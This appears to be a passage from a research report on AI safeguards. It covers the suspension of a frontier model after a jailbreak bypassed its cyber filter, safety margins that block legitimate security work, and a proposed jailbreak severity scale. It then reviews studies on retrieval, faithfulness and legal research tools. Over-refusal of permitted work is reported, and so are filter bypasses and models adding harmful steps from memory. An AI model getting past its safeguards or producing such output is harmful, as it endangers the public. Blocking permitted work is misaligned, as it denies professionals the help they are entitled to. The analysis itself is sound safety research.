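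The government's concern was reasonable, given what it knew. A bypass might have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing partners, and nobody could tell in the first few days whether it worked beyond the examples in the report. Officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, as AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* confirms, so it also had a commercial reason to want the model available.

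Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the only evidence it had received was verbal. It also argued that if regulators withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release a new one. This is a strong objection to withdrawing the model, since nobody knows how to build one without jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle how dangerous this jailbreak was.

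Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account than the first statement, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

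If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. But the technique still got past the filter, and the results are weaker evidence of what else it could have produced. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets or say how many tries the weaker models needed.

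Anthropic's other main defence was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although the US government, the UK institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total looking for one. According to CNAS, however, Anthropic reported in its own documentation for Fable 5 that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked for too few kinds of request to count as universal, but definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a domain, and Cunningham and colleagues required detailed answers to all eight of their questions. In its statement, Anthropic referred only to "a wide range of cyber capabilities" and did not specify how wide.

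Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, including the description of Amazon's report and the comparison with weaker models. On 26 June, CNAS still regarded the severity of the bypass as contested. That day the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

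### The retrained filter

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier before the model returned. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

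The 99% figure comes from a fixed test of only one technique. A filter should do well against an attack that its developer has just trained it to stop. Anthropic does not report the number of trials or a rate for variations on the technique, which an adaptive attacker would try next. It also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats that verdict, but its source is Anthropic. FAR.AI's test is better evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong that summer, because Anthropic neither ran the test nor chose the attacks.

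Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gives no rate for this either, so outsiders can't tell how many mistaken blocks the fix caused.

### The safety margin

Some of these mistaken blocks are intentional, because Anthropic set an unusually wide safety margin for Fable 5 and, as a precaution, blocks some requests that are probably harmless. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list, in four categories, of the security work that the filters are meant to block.

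| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
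| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. At its usual threshold, the filter blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. That is 1,300 more mistaken blocks to stop eight more harmful requests, or about 160 for each. By Hu's formula, the wider margin is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is more than about 160 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes each mistaken block less serious.

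The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose that the filter scores requests by how dangerous they look, that harmful requests score above H, and that the filter blocks everything above a lower threshold T. If a jailbreak lowers every score by an amount δ, it lets through requests that would otherwise have scored between T and T + δ. Harmful requests get through only if

δ > H − T,

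that is, only if the jailbreak lowers scores by more than the width of the margin. A weaker jailbreak still gets past the filter, but it unlocks only requests that the developer had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Real jailbreaks don't lower all scores equally, however. One might have no effect on most requests and still disguise a single dangerous one completely, and a wide margin would then give little protection.

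Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's. This is debatable because, on Anthropic's own list, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is low-risk work, some of which falls within the margin, but writing exploits is in the high-risk category, which Anthropic intends to block outright. Anthropic's best answer is that much weaker models could write the same exploit. That is a good reason to think the output did little harm, but it doesn't show that the filter failed only where Anthropic could tolerate a failure.

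### Who pays for the margin

Mistaken blocks fall mostly on people who work in the fields that the filters cover, so an average over all sessions understates the effect on them. According to Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Those sessions include everyone who used the model for unrelated tasks, such as drafting a letter or planning a holiday.

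Benchmark results give a rough idea of how concentrated the effect is. Counting refusals as failures lowers Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The biology filter probably accounts for more of that drop than the cybersecurity filter. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

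Filters that block legitimate requests hurt security professionals the most, because much of their work looks like an attack. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, makes the same requests as an attacker. A filter can't reliably tell from the text who is asking or whether they have permission. Blocking the tester may also leave a vulnerability in place for someone else to find. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

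Anthropic's main remedy since then has been to vary the filter by customer. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals, all with fewer blocks than ordinary users face, and says that the filters on the company's generally available models still "block most cyber work". Glukhov and colleagues recommended this kind of access control. It suits the problem better than more training would, because vetting supplies information that the text lacks. It doesn't help people who can't pass the vetting or don't apply, and it makes a stolen account more valuable. For biology, Anthropic instead narrowed the margin itself in August.

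### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A wide margin makes the label "jailbroken" less informative. If a developer blocks more harmless requests, getting an answer to any of them can count as a jailbreak, so testers may report more jailbreaks of a cautious filter than of a lax one. The label also covers anything from a trick that extracts one widely known fact to a method that gives novices the abilities of an expert, whether the attack took one try or a month.

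Anthropic therefore proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four criteria.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
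| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for instance if no fix is available soon, but can't lower it.

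Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. Breadth, ease and discoverability wouldn't affect the rating. It would depend entirely on a test that Anthropic ran on its own product, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Such tests also take time. Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence for over two weeks, but officials had to decide within days of the release whether to act.

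Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, a jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous capability scores zero if several companies' models already have that capability, even though the danger may be greater than when only one model had it. The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to fix first, but a government deciding how to protect hospitals or power grids also needs to know how much danger already exists.

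Another problem with adding the scores is that a low score on one criterion can offset a high one on another. A technique that yields expert-level attacks but is narrow, difficult and secret may get the same total as one that is modest in every respect. The option to raise a level is meant to catch such cases, but using it depends on the judgement that a common scale was supposed to make more consistent.

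The scale also combines how much damage an attack could do with how likely people are to use it, so publishing an unchanged technique raises its severity. Software security usually rates the two separately. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends that AI developers learn from two decades of experience with these systems.

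CNAS suggested different criteria a few days before Anthropic's proposal. Both cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people could obtain the technique. CNAS also includes depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, although an attacker who can direct an agent through a whole break-in gains much more than one who gets a single answer. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, which would reduce reliance on the developer's word.

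The industry has continued to work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft.

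Any such scale depends on people reporting what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article by outside researchers, says that developers often provide no clear way to do this and that the researchers have had to go through personal contacts. Anthropic opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension, but it doesn't pay for reports. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remains much more closed. The researchers attribute the difference to outside pressure on the company, since the risks in the more closed programme appear no less severe.

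## Experiments on whether retrieval makes answers more accurate and safer

The most direct test of retrieval is to ask one model the same questions with and without retrieved documents and compare the answers. Any difference comes from the documents or from the instructions that go with them. Outsiders usually can't run this test on products such as Google's AI Overviews or legal research tools, because they can't switch the retrieval off.

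### Accuracy with and without retrieval

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) built chatbots that searched a large set of documents before replying. Their best models gave over 60% fewer hallucinated responses than comparable models without retrieval. The benefit was larger on topics outside the training data. These models were very small by today's standards and stored little factual knowledge, so retrieval could help them a lot.

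Web search still reduces hallucinations in current models, but unevenly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The table gives hallucination rates for two models with and without web search. In programming, the rate is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or similar error. In the other fields, it is the share of checked claims that failed.

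| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The two small increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, could easily be chance. The large drops are real, but they partly reflect how Fan and colleagues scored claims. The researchers told the models to cite sources and, outside programming, failed any claim whose source did not exist or did not support it. A model without search has to cite from memory, so it can fail even when its claim is true. Search therefore improved the citations more than the factual accuracy of the answers, though the study can't show by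 how much.

Search helped models cite real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. One reason so many claims remained unsupported is that many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

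Retrieval helps most when the model could not have known the answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on claims about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs and drug labels. Without search, the models judged the claims correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. When they could choose from a fixed set of search results, their accuracy rose by 27 to 42 percentage points. With OpenAI's own web search, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, rose from 55.7% to 97.5%. These figures exclude replies in which the model declined to give a verdict.

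Retrieval helps less when a model already knows the subject. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that, on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, an open Google model, from 34.7 to 48.5, but helped OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4 much less.

Retrieval can also make a system worse. In *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant for small scientific groups, three models all did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with none. When the search missed the relevant paper, the models tended to treat the information as unavailable, even if they could have answered from memory. One model gave no final answer to 162 of 199 questions and had an overall accuracy of 10%, which implies that it answered about 20 of the other 37 correctly. *MuninAI* recommends letting the model search repeatedly and check what it finds.

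### Evidence that the model does not read

A successful search doesn't help if the model ignores the results. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but Luna said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. It had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

With OpenAI's search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases and relied on the short extracts shown in the results. In the tests with fixed search results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This could partly be because the questions for which models open pages differ from those they answer using only extracts. In a cleaner test, Walters and colleagues put the current Wikipedia page directly into the prompt. Gemma 4 then endorsed none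 of 50 outdated claims about athletes, compared with 14 when it had to find the page itself.

Documents can introduce errors, as they did with Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. It endorsed only 1 of the 50 outdated claims with no documents, 8 of 49 with the current page, and 16 of 49 with search results to choose from. The low first figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned about the transfers, since rejecting or declining to judge nearly every claim would produce the same figure. The search results offered some support for the outdated claims, because the extracts for about 70% of the sports facts mentioned the old club.

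### When the documents do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite, plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a system can apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of this work, gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had a room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. A passage that defines a 404 error as the server failing to find a page is relevant but insufficient. A model that receives only the second passage should respond that it doesn't know, unless it can answer from memory. The story about the room is a popular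 myth, but the first passage still counts as sufficient, so a model that repeats it would give a supported but false answer.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether the text retrieved for each question was sufficient to answer it. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The researchers then compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no documents and 18.6% when given them. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

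Some of the extra answers were wrong. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The two figures don't cover the same questions, and those with insufficient documents may be harder, but that can't explain the whole gap. About 55% of questions in one of the test sets had insufficient documents. If that share applies here, and all the errors Gemma made without documents were on those questions, its error rate on them would have been only about 18%.

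Retrieved documents can raise both accuracy and the number of errors. In a hypothetical example, a cautious model is asked 100 questions, and the search finds enough text to answer 60 of them.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, 100 questions | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Sufficient documents, 60 questions | 51 | 6 | 3 |
| Insufficient documents, 40 questions | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| All questions with documents | 65 | 22 | 13 |

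Retrieval makes each answer more reliable here, since 75% of the answers given are right instead of 60%. But users now receive 22 wrong answers instead of 8, because the model has stopped declining. If s is the share of questions with sufficient documents, and the model answers a share w₁ of those wrongly and a share w₂ of the rest, the overall rate of wrong answers is

s·w₁ + (1 − s)·w₂.

Better search finds sufficient text for more questions, but it doesn't reduce the rate of wrong answers when the text is sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that models often answered wrongly even with sufficient text, for example because they failed to combine two facts from different passages.

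Models may become more confident when they see any related text. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Of four sources that models could search, the open web gave the most accurate answers but was not the best for recognising unanswerable questions. A poor collection of web pages, without Wikipedia, came second for recognising them, perhaps because consistently useless results make it obvious that the answer isn't there.

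Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because Joren and colleagues' models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by guessing, or by filling a gap in the text. The researchers got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, then having the model decline to answer above a chosen level of risk. In some tests, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training models to say "I don't know" was less successful, and the trained models still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

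The models in that study date from 2024, but newer models have the same problem. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with flawed documents. On tasks with several documents, even leading models were right about whether to refuse less than half the time. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help. Some models were overconfident and others too cautious, which fits the contrast between Gemma's wrong answers and the missing answers in *MuninAI*.

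### Harmful answers

Grounding answers in a trusted source can make them less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models with 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, the system retrieved five paragraphs from Wikipedia and told the model to answer only from them. The guard model Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses with retrieval than without it. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

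Two models classified only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets as containing a harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often five of the tested models responded unsafely in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
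| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

An and colleagues read examples and found two patterns. In some responses, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. Gemma's low rate of unsafe responses is less reassuring because the model also refused 22% of harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better evidence that a model can be both safe and useful with documents, since it had the highest accuracy on those questions.

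Classification errors by Llama Guard 2 could account for part of the increase. Without documents, Llama-3-8B refused almost everything, and short refusals are easy to classify as safe. With documents, it gave more substantive answers about dangerous subjects. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 8% of such answers that were harmless, that alone could produce most of the increase. The examples show that some responses were harmful, but not how many. The unsafe categories also range from malware to unlicensed legal advice, so not every response labeled unsafe was dangerous.

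Later studies confirm part of the result. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models tools for searching Wikipedia or the web, and refusals fell on all four test sets. On one set of harmful requests, access to Wikipedia lowered GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 96% to 85% and lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, from 96% to 68%. Adding safety instructions had mixed effects on the same set. It brought Llama 3.2 back from 86% to 97%, close to its original 98%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's rate further, to 76%. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such instructions fail to prevent the drop in refusals.

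Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, also found that models with search tools produced harmful output more often than the same models without them, and that training for usefulness alone made this worse. The effect is avoidable, because when they rewarded one model for safe searches and safe answers as well as usefulness, its harmful output fell by more than 90% while its accuracy stayed about the same.

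*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) is the best test of whether harmless documents are the cause. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so search quality could not affect the result. Five open models answered 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents.

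All five models were most harmful when a document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of questions without documents and 41.3% with such a document. When the documents were only on the same topic, three of the models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related documents, its response included a note that they didn't contain the answer, followed by steps from memory.

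All five models were safest when given random documents, so extra text alone does not weaken safety training. This counts against Yu and colleagues' view that the harm is largely independent of what the model retrieves. But this safety was partly accidental, because models often refused on the grounds that the documents lacked the information. They might comply if given a better search tool.

An and colleagues' central finding therefore holds for some models but not in general. Testing a model without documents is a poor way to predict how safe it will be with them, especially when the corpus contains harmful information. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded commercial models because the study's questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

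### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Another kind of test skips the search and gives the model a document, then checks whether its answer sticks to that document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark from Google, does this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens and requests that call for long answers. Two judge models decide whether the document supports every claim in a response, and the benchmark averages their verdicts into a score. A response that doesn't address the request fails, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing.

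*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from the second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%, well below GPT-5, so a newer model is not always more faithful.

These scores do not mean that a quarter or more of the claims were unsupported, because a single bad claim fails the whole response. If a response makes n claims, and the document supports each with probability q independently, the response passes with probability

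qⁿ.

A model whose responses contain 20 claims would score 70% if the document supported 98.2% of them. A model that writes longer answers can therefore score lower even if the document supports the same share of its claims.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had rated about 79% fully supported. The new judges agreed with the human ratings on 76% and 72% of responses. A judge that approved everything would have agreed on 79% while finding no errors. The reported precision and recall are enough to calculate how often each judge approved unsupported responses and how often it rejected supported ones. The table includes the three judges from the first version, tested with its original instructions.

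| Judge | Unsupported responses approved | Supported responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 71% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 72% | 21% |

The change of judges was a clear improvement, but it makes scores from the two versions incomparable. The new judges are still far from reliable. On these 320 responses, their average score would be about 70%, compared with 79% from people. With the same error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, and one that made such a claim in every response would score 42%. Real differences between models would then be nearly three times as large as the reported ones. These estimates are rough, because only 68 of the responses were unsupported and the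 judges may treat some models' writing differently. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the 42% minimum these error rates imply, so either the error rates vary or many of its responses failed for dodging the request.

### Detectors of unsupported claims

A judge of this kind can also run in a live product as an output filter for accuracy. A typical detector splits the answer into individual claims, finds the source passage most relevant to each, and estimates whether that passage supports the claim. The product can then remove unsupported claims, warn the reader, or have the model try again.

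Checking every claim with a large model is slow and expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters on realistic factual errors generated by GPT-4. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines existing collections of claims and source documents. This makes it practical to check every answer, although GPT-4's accuracy is now a modest standard.

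Detectors make more errors on harder cases. In *FaithBench* (2024), people marked hallucinations in summaries by ten models, and detectors were right only about 50% of the time. But *FaithBench* used articles whose summaries existing detectors had often disagreed about. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50% however good they are. The result shows that hard cases exist, but it is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary text.

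Stronger models judge the same summaries more accurately. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that its method reached 84.0% balanced accuracy with OpenAI's o3-mini and 60.8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on supported and on unsupported summaries, so guessing would give 50%. However, the method gives the judge model examples of human-marked errors in other summaries of the same article, which a live product answering from new documents doesn't have.

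A detector's accuracy also depends on how much of the source it reads. Fan and colleagues' judge searches for the cited source in up to five rounds, opens the full text, including PDFs, and compares the claim with the roughly 1,500 most relevant words. It agreed with human raters about whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for an older method that reads only search extracts. Two human raters agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims, so some of the remaining disagreement concerns claims that are open to interpretation. The comparison covered only about 120 claims, all about research papers.

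Errors like these affect every study that uses a detector as its judge, just as a judge's errors distort attack success rates. If Fan and colleagues' judge is right about 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, the reported fall from 84.0% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on research papers corresponds to a true fall from about 95% to 23%. When the judge's error rates are the same with and without search, they make retrieval look less helpful than it is. If the judge errs more often in one condition, this can bias the comparison in either direction. For example, a judge that easily spots sources the model invented from memory but misses subtle misreadings of real ones would exaggerate the benefit of search.

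In live use, a detector of unsupported claims has an advantage over a filter for dangerous content because unsupported claims are common. If a detector is right 84% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, and 30% of claims are unsupported, about 69% of its flags will be correct. If only 2% are unsupported, about 10% will be. Longer answers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the detector's mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one claim in 83% of answers that contain ten claims, all supported. It is therefore better suited to marking claims for a reader to check than to blocking whole answers.

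## Audits of search and research products that cite sources

Auditors send a finished product a set of queries and grade its answers to show how often users get a bad answer to queries like those in the test. They can't measure how much retrieval helps because they can't switch it off.

### Legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three tools that US lawyers use to research cases and statutes: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 queries before the test to show that they hadn't picked questions the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about law that varies by court or had recently changed, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that rested on a false premise.

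People with legal training graded every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly sourced. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete, and the fourth column of figures excludes all incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 words |
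| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half | 175 words |

In the third column, Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it answered so few questions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, even though Magesh and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge.

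Westlaw's long answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written 350-word answers, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error. Length seems to explain some but not all of the gap. The sampling error for each tool's overall rate is 5 to 7 points either way, which is too small to close the gap.

Many of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the cited case. Westlaw gave the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in one case. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented one ruling as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

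As the last example shows, Magesh and colleagues graded strictly enough to count an answer as a hallucination if it faithfully quoted a retrieved ruling that no longer applied. An audit that only compares claims with cited pages would pass such an answer, so the legal rates are not comparable with the rates for Google below. Human graders also disagree on some answers. A fourth person, who graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades, reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them.

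### The vendors' replies and later legal tests

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that it had built the tool to search its own practice guides, not cases and statutes, and gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The objection was fair, and Ask Practical Law AI's limited scope accounts for many of its incomplete answers. In the researchers' tests, Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters also argued that researchers should do such studies in partnership with the industry.

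In a second reply, Thomson Reuters put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90%, based on its answers to hundreds of real research questions, which two lawyers graded and a third adjudicated. It suggested that the Stanford set included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. This probably explains part of the difference, but the tools did best on the false-premise questions, which seem the least natural, and their hallucination rates stayed high on general research questions. Without the company's questions and grades, outsiders can't tell whether its customers ask easier questions or its graders were more lenient.

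LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the company said "our promise is not perfection" and promised only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. As in its earlier advertising, this meant only that the links led to real documents.

Later tests had mixed results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 research questions supplied by law firms, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Three specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. Unlike the Stanford study, the test also included practising lawyers working without generative AI. They scored 69% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and style, while the AI products scored 74% to 78%. The lawyers lost some points because their shorter answers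 left out elements the graders were looking for.

These accuracy figures are averages of scores that allow partial credit, so they don't mean that a fifth of the answers contained an error. The market leaders were all missing from the test, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The selection of products also probably favours good results, because Vals AI tests only those whose makers agree and lets makers withdraw before publication.

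Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, on a narrower task in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states, using features that the companies sell for comparing state laws. Westlaw answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw found 91% of the laws in question but also reported 596 that, according to the answer key, did not exist. Lexis+ AI reported 97 such laws but found 29% of the real ones.

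A tool with no knowledge of the law could have done about as well. The error counts imply that roughly two fifths of the correct answers were "yes", so answering "no" every time would have scored close to 60%. (The paper's own baseline, which always answers "yes", scores 50%, which doesn't quite fit those counts.)

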